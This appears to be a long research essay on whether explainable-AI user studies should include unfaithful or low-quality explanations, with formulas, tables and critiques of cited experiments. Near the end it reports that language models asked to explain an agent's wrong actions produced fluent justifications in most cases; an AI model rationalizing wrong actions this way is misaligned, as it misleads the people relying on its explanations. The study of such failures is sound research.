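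On average, people accepted 4.02 of the five real highlights and rejected 2.41 of the five random ones, so they judged 6.43 of the ten correctly. Accepting everything would have got five right. People could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but they still accepted about 52% of the random highlights, compared with about 80% of the real ones.

The study used only ten reviews, and the random highlights were on different reviews from the real ones, so the reviews themselves could account for some of the difference. The "real" highlights may also have been unfaithful to the model. In the tests by Basu and Chakraborty, gradients did worse than random words in half of the configurations that used them. Participants were judging plausibility, meaning whether the words fit a label, since they could not have known which words the model had used.

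Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied plausibility and faithfulness separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each classifier came with an invented explanation, made up of a plausible or implausible highlighted region and a faithfulness score that was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants learned beforehand what the score meant and that every model was 97% accurate.

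The study had three tasks. In one, the researchers made the students the experts by teaching only them to tell male from female monarch butterflies. In another, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The third was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors already know how to do. This design helps separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of being a doctor.

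People who knew the subject, whether students looking at butterflies or doctors looking at X-rays, followed plausibility. They tended to trust a model if the highlighted region made sense to them, even when the faithfulness score indicated that the explanation did not reflect the model. People who did not know the subject tended to follow the score. The results were all statistically significant for experts, but not for non-experts. Han and colleagues give their significance threshold as 0.0001, but the correction they describe (0.05 divided by 36 tests) gives about 0.0014, so they may have been stricter than they intended.

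This study does not test whether people can spot an unfaithful explanation unaided, because the score revealed the answer. The non-experts also had little else to base their judgment on. But the result is discouraging for experts, because if a plausible picture outweighs an explicit warning, it will probably also convince them when there is no warning. Domain knowledge did help in the bird study, where experts resisted wrong advice better than non-experts. It helps people judge whether the AI's answer is right, which is a different skill from judging whether an explanation is faithful.

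People's sense of how well they are doing does not reliably warn them either. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell only to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI's decisions. These ratings correlated with actual accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (.28 to .43), but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise. Cabitza and colleagues found no significant drop in confidence when explanations were misleading and conclude that students did not notice the problem. But with 22 students and a p-value of .086, the study could easily have missed a real drop. They also cite earlier work in which people trusted even placebo explanations, which contain no real information, about as much as genuine ones.

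Feedback may help, because it lets people find out when an explanation has misled them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which an AI advised people. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both explanations and feedback, but to fall short of it when they received explanations without feedback. The studies may also have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that feedback was the cause. Feedback also does not make up for a bad explanation. The participants who saw shifted heatmaps got feedback after each of their 20 training trials, but average accuracy during training rose clearly above chance only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct.

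## Should user studies include low-quality explanations?

Researchers rarely show people wrong explanations on purpose. Baer and colleagues list only three earlier experiments that varied correctness directly, the ones with birds, buildings and logic puzzles. In a typical user study, participants see explanations that the researchers believe are good. Whether the results apply to people who use the method in their work depends on how many bad explanations those people will see and how much harm these do.

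### How researchers run user studies now

Most XAI papers contain no user study. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 XAI papers from the past decade. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned people testing or evaluating something, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because the search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study". It could therefore have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would only raise the figure to 7%.

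Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The 11% is approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, cite a figure of about 20% for projects that evaluate explanations in some way.

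In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. They conclude that most of the studies are hard to reproduce, do not discuss their limitations, lack a baseline or placebo explanations, and do not closely reflect real users and settings. A study needs a group that sees no explanation to show whether a bad explanation is worse than none, and a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown any explanation at all.

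Some studies include bad explanations, but only to make a new method look good. Suh and colleagues came across papers that asked participants to choose between the new method and a clearly worse alternative, with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Readers learn little from such a comparison about the new method's own failures. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications, and in about half of the publications the user study was an add-on to a technical innovation, which gives researchers an incentive to choose a weak alternative.

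Researchers may also assume that their explanations are good without checking. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 people written scenarios, such as a bank's AI refusing a loan, and asked them to rank six styles of explanation. The instructions told participants that the AI was reliable and accurate. No real model made the decisions, so the explanations had no model to be faithful or unfaithful to. Participants ranked the most complete explanation highest for trust. This result is useful for choosing a style, but it doesn't show whether trust would be justified. Ahn and colleagues say they assumed the explanations were accurate, and they suggest research on misleading ones.

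### The cherry-picking charge

Critics also accuse XAI researchers of cherry-picking explanations for correct predictions. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) traces this charge to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

Rudin's own, slightly different complaint was about demonstrations that include only the saliency map for the correct label. An image classifier scores every possible label, so a researcher can draw a map for any of them. In one example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks convincing until the reader sees the nearly identical map for "transverse flute". If the maps for all labels look alike, they would look just as good for a classifier that was always wrong.

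Rudin's version of the criticism calls for adding the flute map, while Pafla and colleagues' version calls for adding misclassified photographs. A demonstration could make either change without the other.

Neither Rudin nor Pafla and colleagues count how often researchers do either of these things. The closest figure is for weak evidence in general. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, a third of which evaluated their methods only with anecdotal evidence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also warn that researchers who inspect pictures by eye can pick unrepresentative ones without meaning to, and compare the process to a Rorschach test.

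Readers also can't easily detect the selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that describe what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income for a refused loan applicant. A decision usually has many true explanations of this kind, so a bank could show the one about income and withhold one about gender. Even under strong assumptions about transparency, the cherry-picked explanations could look statistically the same as ordinary variation. The paper therefore recommends fixing the rules for generating and reporting explanations in advance.

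Pafla and colleagues' own experiment suggests how much a study's results can depend on which predictions it includes. They asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to reading-comprehension questions, and half of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to perform worse. Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who used it scored highest, though the groups' scores did not differ significantly. If all the answers had been correct, trusting the AI would presumably have helped people score well, and the ratings might have looked like a good guide to performance. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% error rate may explain the negative correlation.

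### The argument for inclusion

The case for including low-quality explanations has four steps:

1. Explanation methods in use fail at a rate that matters.
2. Users usually cannot tell which explanations have failed.
3. Good and bad explanations affect users differently.
4. A study meant to predict a method's effect in use must therefore show the mix of good and bad explanations that users would meet.

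A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Let $G$ be the average effect of a good explanation on users' performance, compared with no explanation, and let $B$ be the average effect of a bad one. If a share $q$ of the explanations are bad, the average effect in use is

$$E=(1-q)\,G+q\,B$$

A study that shows only good explanations measures $G$, so it overstates the effect in use by

$$G-E=q\,(G-B)$$

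Take an invented case in which good explanations raise users' accuracy by 6 percentage points and bad ones lower it by 9.

| Share of bad explanations | Effect in use (points) | Overstatement by a study of good ones only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5.25 | 0.75 |
| 15% | +3.75 | 2.25 |
| 30% | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 7.5 |

The method stops being useful at $q=G/(G-B)=6/15=0.4$. Above that value, users would do better without explanations, but a study that used only good explanations would still report a gain of 6 points.

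The gaps between good and bad explanations are smaller in real experiments. In the buildings experiment, people were 4.6 points more accurate with correct explanations, and 1.9 points less accurate with wrong ones, than people who saw only GPT-4o's answers. Taken at face value, these differences put the break-even share of wrong explanations at 4.6/6.5, or about 71%. At a failure rate of 15%, a study that showed only correct explanations would overstate the benefit by about 1 point. In the bird experiment, the gap was 12.6 points for non-experts who saw pictures, so the overstatement at 15% would be about 1.9 points.

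These calculations may combine incompatible numbers. The 15% is close to the highest top-word failure rate in the beer study, which tested faithfulness, while the wrong explanations of buildings described the wrong architectural style. The formula works only if $q$ and $B$ use the same definition of "bad", and no study described so far measures both for the same method and users.

### Do explanations fail often enough?

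Rudin argues that explanations of a black-box model cannot all be right, because a perfect explanation would be the model itself. People rely sensibly on many sources that are wrong one time in ten, so Rudin goes too far in concluding that users cannot trust an explanation model at all if it is right only 90% of the time. Whether the errors matter depends on how much harm they do. In the invented case, a 10% failure rate would reduce the benefit from 6 points to 4.5, which might or might not change a decision to use the method.

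Rudin's 90% also refers to how often a simple explanation model gives the same output as the original model. High agreement can hide unfaithful explanations, because an explanation model could match every prediction and still use different features from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

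The measured rates described earlier range from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the test and the method. They are high enough to matter in some settings, but nobody has a figure that applies to explanations in general. An average can also hide large differences between settings. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' self-explanations brought gains on average, but for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations brought no measurable gain or were misleading overall. Anyone who wants to know $q$ for a particular product will have to measure it for that product.

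### Can users tell which explanations failed?

Users mostly cannot tell when an explanation is bad, as the experiments with random highlights and shifted heatmaps showed. Professionals have trouble too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of researchers and practitioners reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and only 11.8% had run a user study to evaluate their own explanations.

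The argument for including bad explanations holds even if users recognize and ignore all of them. In that case, $B$ would be zero, the effect in use would be $(1-q)G$, and a study of good explanations alone would still overstate the benefit by $qG$. In the invented case with 15% bad explanations, the overstatement would fall from 2.25 points to 0.9. The size of the error therefore depends partly on how well users spot bad explanations, which a study that includes them can measure.

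### Do good and bad explanations have different effects?

If $G$ and $B$ were equal, leaving out bad explanations would do no harm, however common they were. The evidence that $G$ and $B$ differ is strongest when the errors are large. People learned much less from heatmaps that missed 30% of the relevant region than from correct ones, but the result for heatmaps that missed 15% was inconclusive.

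It is less clear whether bad explanations are worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, based on the experiments on wolves, leaves and ImageNet photographs, in which some people trained with maps that ignored the network. The scores support this for the wolves and the ImageNet photographs, but not for the leaves.

Ordinary explanations can also have almost no benefit, in which case a study that leaves out bad ones would overstate little unless the bad ones do real damage. In a large experiment with placebo explanations, Kolter and co-authors (2020) found that feature attributions were only marginally useful and in certain cases led to worse decisions. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested people on guessing ages from photographs. Explanations of single predictions, shown without the predictions, had only small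 and non-significant effects on accuracy. The researchers also deliberately showed faulty explanations. Hiding how well the model performed did not significantly change the effect of these explanations, although the researchers had expected it to.

Differences in explanation quality might partly explain why user studies have produced conflicting results. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations had mixed effects on trust and objective understanding, though people generally felt they understood more. If some studies included a larger share of bad explanations than others, the same method could help in one study and fail in another. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and participants.

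### Must a study copy the real mix?

The final step of the argument is too strong. If the formula holds, a researcher can show good and bad explanations in equal numbers, measure $G$ and $B$, and calculate the effect for any $q$. The study has to include bad explanations to measure $B$, but their share does not have to match their share in practice.

The formula holds only if bad explanations do not change how people read the good ones. They easily could, and then the real mix of good and bad explanations matters. If 20% of explanations are bad in the invented case, the formula gives a benefit of 3 points. If users notice a few errors and start to ignore sound explanations too, $G$ might fall from 6 to 4, and the benefit would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 9 = 1.4 points. If the errors make users more careful instead, $B$ might improve from −9 to −4, and the benefit would be 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points.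 Either outcome is possible, since Baer and colleagues cite studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which poor ones reduced it.

The formula is least suitable when people learn a general rule from many explanations, as they do in forward simulation. Each explanation adds to the same understanding of the model, so a few bad ones may spoil what people learned from the good ones. The choice of representative examples is therefore important, but *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) calls it an under-explored topic. Participants in that study saw example images with saliency maps and then predicted a classifier's output on new images. They were right 60.7% of the time. They expected the classifier to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%.

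The mix also needs a realistic share of correct AI answers. As the bird experiment showed, a convincing explanation can help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, so $G$ depends on the AI's accuracy. A study that shows only correct predictions will tend to overstate $G$. Many experiments instead make half of the AI's answers wrong, which can make sound explanations look harmful.

### Objections and replies

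A researcher may legitimately want to know only what a faithful explanation can achieve at best, and including bad explanations would obscure the answer. A best-case study is especially informative when it finds no benefit, because there is then little reason to expect one from a mixture that includes worse explanations. For example, more than half of the participants in Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct heatmaps still failed to predict the AI well. A positive result, however, gives only an upper limit on the effect in actual use. The researchers also need to test their explanations to establish that they are faithful.

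Bad explanations also make a study more expensive, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. In the invented case, if 10% of explanations are bad, the effect falls from 6 points to 4.5 and the study needs about 1.8 times as many people. If 30% are bad, the effect falls to 1.5 points and the study needs 16 times as many. The added cost depends on how much participants are paid. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports spending about $4,000 on a study with 173 participants, who each received $20 plus bonuses. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total.

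A study of good explanations alone is cheaper because it looks for a larger effect than users will get. If a benefit of 1.5 points is too small to detect with an affordable number of people, it may also be too small to justify the method. Cost is a stronger objection to including bad explanations when researchers want to measure $B$ separately. If 50 people each see 20 explanations and 10% are bad, the study collects 900 responses to good explanations but only 100 to bad ones. The estimate of $B$ is about three times as uncertain as the estimate of $G$, if responses vary equally in both cases. A study can also be less sensitive than planned. Baer and colleagues chose their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, but scores varied more than they had expected, so the detectable difference between the groups at 100% and 85% was about 10 points.

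The ethical objection is most serious in medicine and law, where a misleading explanation could contribute to a wrong treatment or sentence. Researchers should not use false explanations in decisions about real patients or defendants. But a study can include bad explanations without affecting real decisions. Han and colleagues showed doctors hypothetical classifiers and explanations. Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI, and their university's ethics board approved the study. Participants can still leave with false beliefs, so researchers should tell them afterwards what was wrong with the explanations.

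Leaving bad explanations out of the study does not protect patients, because doctors will still see them if the method goes into use, without a researcher to correct them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. However, people may be less careful in a simulation, where nobody's health is at stake, so its results may not transfer fully to a clinic.

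Another objection is that researchers have no agreed test for a low-quality explanation. Martens and colleagues list seven ways explanations can be bad. They can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked, or they can reveal private information. Baer and colleagues note that even faithfulness has no standard that applies across all settings, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes one of its best-known tests.

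Misclassified explanations make it harder to measure $G$ and $B$. Suppose that 60% of the explanations that fail a test are truly bad, but so are 10% of those that pass. The measured difference between the two groups will then be only half the true one (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). In the invented case, it would be 7.5 points instead of 15, and a small study could miss it. Researchers can still measure the overall effect in use without such a test, by showing people an unselected sample of the method's explanations and comparing their results with those of people who see none. They need a test only to find out which explanations did the harm, and they should then name the test and limit their conclusions to the kind of failure it detects.

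If researchers look through the explanations and remove the obviously bad ones, they select for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that, in the sanity checks described earlier, the maps of a randomized network sometimes looked very similar to the originals even though a numerical measure could distinguish them.

In the experiment with highlighted reviews, participants accepted about 80% of real highlights and 52% of random ones, which gives a rough idea of how well such screening would work. If 15 of every 100 explanations are bad, researchers who accepted them at those rates would keep about 68 of the 85 good ones and 8 of the 15 bad ones. The share of bad explanations would fall only from 15% to about 10%, and the remaining bad ones would be those that looked most convincing. Choosing bad examples by eye instead fills the study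 with absurd explanations that users could easily reject, which makes bad explanations seem less dangerous than they are.

### Which explanations each research question calls for

Whether a study should include low-quality explanations therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Research question | Explanations to show | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can faithful explanations help people at all? | Only ones that pass a stated test of faithfulness | The benefit in use |
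| How will this method affect its users? | Its unselected output, including explanations of wrong predictions | Which explanations helped or harmed |
| How much harm do bad explanations do? | Good and bad ones, identified by a stated test | The benefit in use, unless the share of bad ones there is known |
| Can users recognize bad explanations? | Good and bad ones, equally plausible and without labels | Whether users would check in everyday work |
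| Does the content matter, or only the presence of an explanation? | Genuine and placebo explanations | How often genuine ones fail |
| Which style do people prefer? | Written examples are enough | Whether people should trust the explanations |

For all but the last two questions, researchers also need a group that sees no explanation if they want to claim that explanations help or harm compared with having none. They go wrong when they collect data for one row and draw conclusions about another. For example, they might use a preference study to claim that a method improves decisions, or an experiment with perfect explanations to justify giving doctors an untested method.

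## How to sample, show and report low-quality explanations in a study

Researchers can include low-quality explanations in a study by sampling the system's explanations at random, or by deliberately showing bad explanations more often than the system produces them and correcting for this in the analysis. They can also build explanations with a known amount of error, or use empty or random explanations as a control.

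| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the system's output | The average effect in use | It yields few bad explanations, so their harm is hard to measure |
| Oversampling of bad explanations, with reweighting | The effects of good and bad explanations, and the average in use | It fails if bad explanations change how people treat good ones |
| Controlled levels of correctness | How harm grows with the size of the error | Artificial errors may differ from real ones |
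| Placebo or random explanations | Whether the content of an explanation matters | It gives no information on how often real explanations fail |

### Drawing explanations at random

If 10% of a system's explanations are bad and each participant sees a random set of 20, a participant has about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of seeing no bad explanations and about a 4% chance of seeing five or more.

This variation matters little if every participant gets a separate draw. About one person in eight will see no bad explanation, but 50 participants will still give about 100 responses to bad ones. If everyone sees the same 20 explanations, the whole study has a 12% chance of containing no bad ones, and recruiting more people does not help. In the invented case from the previous section, good explanations raise accuracy by 6 points and bad ones lower it by 9, so the true average effect when 10% are bad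 is a gain of 4.5 points. A fixed set with no bad explanations would give a gain of 6 points, and one with four would give 3. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad explanation, a fixed set needs 29 explanations, or 99 if only 3% are bad.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested the same kind of explanation on a fixed and a random sample and got different results. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model and LIME highlights. In the "selective" version, the software greyed out highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to". (This is a different sense of "selective" from the one in the beer study.)

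In the first experiment, participants who got a selective version first judged which words mattered in ten other reviews, and the software learned from each person's judgments what to grey out. All 118 participants then saw the same 20 reviews, and the selective versions did not significantly improve accuracy. Mistakes were heavily concentrated in two of the reviews. The second experiment had 161 participants in four groups, and the software learned from the judgments collected in the first experiment. Two groups saw the same 20 reviews as before, and there was again no significant difference, with a slight trend against the selective version. The other two groups saw randomly drawn reviews. With selective rather than original highlights, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%.

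With about 40 people per group, chance may explain part of the difference between the two samples. But a team that ran only the fixed version would have concluded that the method does not improve decisions. The study also concerns plausibility, because the software greyed out words based on what people find relevant, not on what the model used.

### Oversampling bad explanations

A random draw is inefficient if researchers want to know how much harm the bad explanations do. They can instead make half of the explanations bad and weight the results afterwards. Suppose people get 70% of cases right without explanations, 76% with good ones and 61% with bad ones. The plain average over a half-and-half sample is 68.5%, which makes the explanations look harmful. Weighting by the shares in use gives

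$$0.9\times 76\%+0.1\times 61\%=74.5\%$$

which is the correct gain of 4.5 points.

Oversampling bad explanations improves the estimate of harm but worsens the estimate of the average. With 1,000 responses, a study that oversamples gets 500 for each kind of explanation, instead of about 900 for good ones and 100 for bad ones. If responses are independent and equally variable, this cuts the uncertainty about the bad explanations by more than half but increases the uncertainty about the weighted average by 28%, because good explanations make up 90% of that average and now have fewer responses.

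Lai and colleagues' random sample shows how much weighting can matter with real data. They oversampled wrong predictions rather than bad explanations, but the arithmetic is the same. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the experiment but on only 14.8% of the test set. The accuracies in the first two rows follow from the rates at which people agreed with the AI.

| Reviews | Original highlights | Selective highlights | Gain (points) |
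|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93.6% | 95.1% | 1.5 |
| AI wrong | 55.6% | 68.5% | 12.9 |
| Half of the AI's answers wrong, as in the experiment | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 |
| 14.8% of the AI's answers wrong, as in the test set | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 |

The selective highlights mainly helped people reject wrong answers, so the gain falls by more than half when wrong answers are as rare as they are in the test set.

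If a study over-samples some kinds of cases, weighting the results can correct the average, but only if every kind was sampled. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, participants predicted a classifier's output on 14 images. They were right 79.4% of the time when the classifier had correctly recognized an object, 46.9% when it had reported an object that was not there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. With six images of the first kind and four of each of the others, the average is 57.9%. Weighting the results as if nine in ten images were of the first kind, with the errors evenly split, would raise it to about 76%. The weighted average still would not describe ordinary use, because two kinds of cases were missing. The researchers left out images with high classification scores because pilot participants had found them easy to predict, and they included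 no cases in which the classifier correctly reported that an object was absent.

The weights are also estimates. If 20 out of 200 randomly chosen explanations fail a test, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. In the invented case, this alone makes the average effect uncertain between 3.8 and 5.0 points. If explanations fail more often when the prediction is wrong, researchers need four weights instead of two. These are the shares of cases with each combination of right or wrong prediction and passing or failing explanation.

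The most serious problem is that people who see many bad explanations may stop trusting the rest. Suppose that when half the explanations in a sample are bad, people pay less attention to all of them, so the gain from good ones drops from 6 points to 2 and the loss from bad ones drops from 9 to 3. Reweighting the results to 10% bad explanations gives a gain of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points, but users who actually see 10% bad explanations would gain 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. Reweighting corrects for how often each kind of explanation appears, but not for how people would have reacted to a different mix.

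To check whether bad explanations change how people respond to good ones, researchers can randomly assign some participants to a sample with 10% bad explanations and others to a sample with 50%, then compare the two groups' responses to the same good explanations. If the responses are close, weighting is reasonable. A simpler check is to randomize the order of the explanations and compare responses to good ones before and after participants have seen bad ones. This check is weaker because participants also get tired or better at the task as the study goes on.

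### Controlled errors and placebos

Bad explanations from a real system may occur mainly on difficult inputs, so researchers should show each input with a good explanation to some participants and a bad one to others, as with the logic puzzles. Researchers who create the errors themselves, as Baer and colleagues did with their shifted heatmaps, can also vary the size of the error. To predict harm in real use from such results, they would still need to measure how large the method's real errors are and check whether these resemble the artificial ones.

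*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebo explanations with informative ones in chess. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles, then up to five test puzzles without help. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece shields a more valuable one behind it.

When participants made a wrong move in practice, a chess program recommended the right one. One group got only this recommendation. Another group also got a placebo explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. A third group got the recommendation with an "actionable" explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the study does not test LIME, SHAP or any other automatic method.

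The score for a puzzle was

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

so a two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

People who received actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people who received placebos (p = .024). But the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice section (p = .504) or with the program (p = .851). A satisfaction questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

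Shymanski and colleagues also make claims that their data do not support. They write in their abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality, but placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. They treat the lack of a significant difference between placebo and actionable explanations as evidence that both were equally satisfying, but with groups of 32 and 35 people, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the test, actionable explanations did not significantly outperform no explanation, so part of their lead over placebos could come from placebos doing harm. A placebo group therefore cannot replace a group without explanations.

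Random explanations are a different control from placebos, which give people no new information. Randomly highlighted words or pixels can direct people's attention to the wrong place, so a method that beats random highlights may still be worse than no highlights.

### Fixing the selection rule in advance

A sample is no longer random if researchers can redraw it until they like the result. If 10% of explanations are bad, a researcher who draws five sets of 20 and keeps the one with the fewest bad explanations has a 48% chance of keeping a set with no bad ones. Publishing the random seed would not reveal the four discarded sets, because rerunning the code with that seed reproduces only the set the researcher kept.

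*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* examines cherry-picking when a provider can choose among several explanations of one decision. It counts an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best one available under the provider's true criterion. In one demonstration, the provider generated ten explanations per person, using different random seeds, for a model trained on census income data. The stated rule was to report the explanation that changed the fewest features, but the provider also avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status.

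An auditor who had the full code and checked the first 10 people would have found nothing wrong, because each reported explanation tied for the fewest changes. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations exposed the provider. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10 random cases would find nothing 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of catching at least one such explanation.

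A provider can also choose the criterion after looking at the explanations. In one loan example, the explanation that changes the fewest features changes the applicant's gender. Under another common criterion, the distance between the original and altered applicant, the best explanation does not change gender. Both criteria are reasonable, so a provider who wants to hide the role of gender can report the second one.

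Researchers who run user studies have the same freedom, although the paper does not discuss such studies. They can choose which cases to show, and they can choose a test of explanation quality after seeing which one gives the clearest result. The standard tests often disagree, so the choice of test can decide which explanations count as bad. The paper recommends declaring random seeds in advance, or using a fixed protocol that combines results over several seeds, and both remedies also apply to user studies. Rerunning a study's code can confirm that it produces the reported sample, but only a rule recorded beforehand gives readers a reason to believe that the researchers drew no other samples.

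Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, show what happens without such a record. They used the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini to explain the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. For each model, they picked 20 cases in which the program had acted wrongly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each produced a fluent justification in 16 of the 20 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%).

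The 95% intervals are 58% to 92% for the first two and 76% to 99% for Gemini. They are valid only if the 20 cases are a random sample of wrong actions, but the experiment's logs do not record how the researchers chose them. If the researchers happened to choose cases that were easy to justify, the true rate could be well below the intervals, and no formula can correct for an unknown selection rule. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out cherry-picking.

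Even for those 20 cases, the rates are hard to interpret for other reasons. The cases all come from about eight days of data. The researchers counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the program's own planner had rated an action in the other direction as better, but they wrote down this definition only after the experiment. The language models were given a demand forecast, not the demand that followed. Raval and colleagues also asked them to explain why the program had chosen the action, which presumes there was a good reason, and did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the situation. The study therefore shows that these models often justify wrong actions when asked for a reason, but it does not establish how often.

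### Systems that withhold poor explanations

Some systems may filter explanations before users see them, which changes what a study should sample. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose a filter called REX. It gives each explanation a quality score $\phi$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{nothing} & \text{if }\phi(x)<\tau\\ \text{prediction and explanation} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

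If the score is too low, the user gets neither the explanation nor the prediction and has to decide without help. A higher threshold stops more bad explanations but leaves people with more decisions to make alone. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to match either the number of cases people can handle or the share of low-quality explanations in the training data.

REX learns the score from examples labelled as high or low quality. For each example, it receives the explanation's feature scores and measures of its faithfulness and stability (how similar it stays over ten runs). People can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples, for instance by slightly changing the flagged scores in an otherwise good explanation and keeping its label.

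In the main experiments, an explanation counts as high quality only if it passes on faithfulness, stability and plausibility. The least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% always fail, however good or bad the explanations are, so these percentages are not failure rates. Plausibility is simulated with a list of features that should or should not matter. Because failing one criterion is enough, between 27% and 60% of explanations are low quality, depending on the dataset.

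The researchers tested REX on Kernel SHAP explanations of linear classifiers, using five datasets. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that REX scores a randomly chosen high-quality explanation above a randomly chosen low-quality one. It ranged from 0.67 on synthetic breast cancer records to 0.99 on reoffending records. Filters based on the model's confidence or on how unusual the input was did worse on every dataset, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a good explanation.

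The high values are less impressive than they look, because REX receives enough information to work out the labels. It gets the measures of faithfulness and stability that decide two of the criteria, and the feature scores that decide the third, so in principle it could filter perfectly just by learning the rule. When a language model replaced the fixed list for judging plausibility, the AUROC on the reoffending records fell from 0.99 to 0.70.

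Stradiotti and colleagues also tested REX on human ratings. They trained a model of 50 decision trees to estimate the chance that a football shot results in a goal, and explained its estimates for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. Five people rated the plausibility of each explanation from 1 to 5, based on how well it matched their own account of the estimate. The researchers removed explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, which left 718, and counted an average rating below 3 as low quality. REX detected the low-quality explanations with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 0.5 for guessing. In practice, a filter would also have to handle explanations that raters dispute.

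The table gives a rough estimate of what these values mean for users if 30 of 100 explanations are bad and a filter withholds 25 of the 100. It assumes that the scores of good and bad explanations follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Bad explanations withheld | Good explanations withheld | Bad explanations among the 75 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 11 | 14 | 19 (25%) |
| 0.94 | 21 | 4 | 9 (12%) |

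At 0.64, the filter withholds more good explanations than bad ones, and the share of bad explanations that users see falls only from 30% to 25%.

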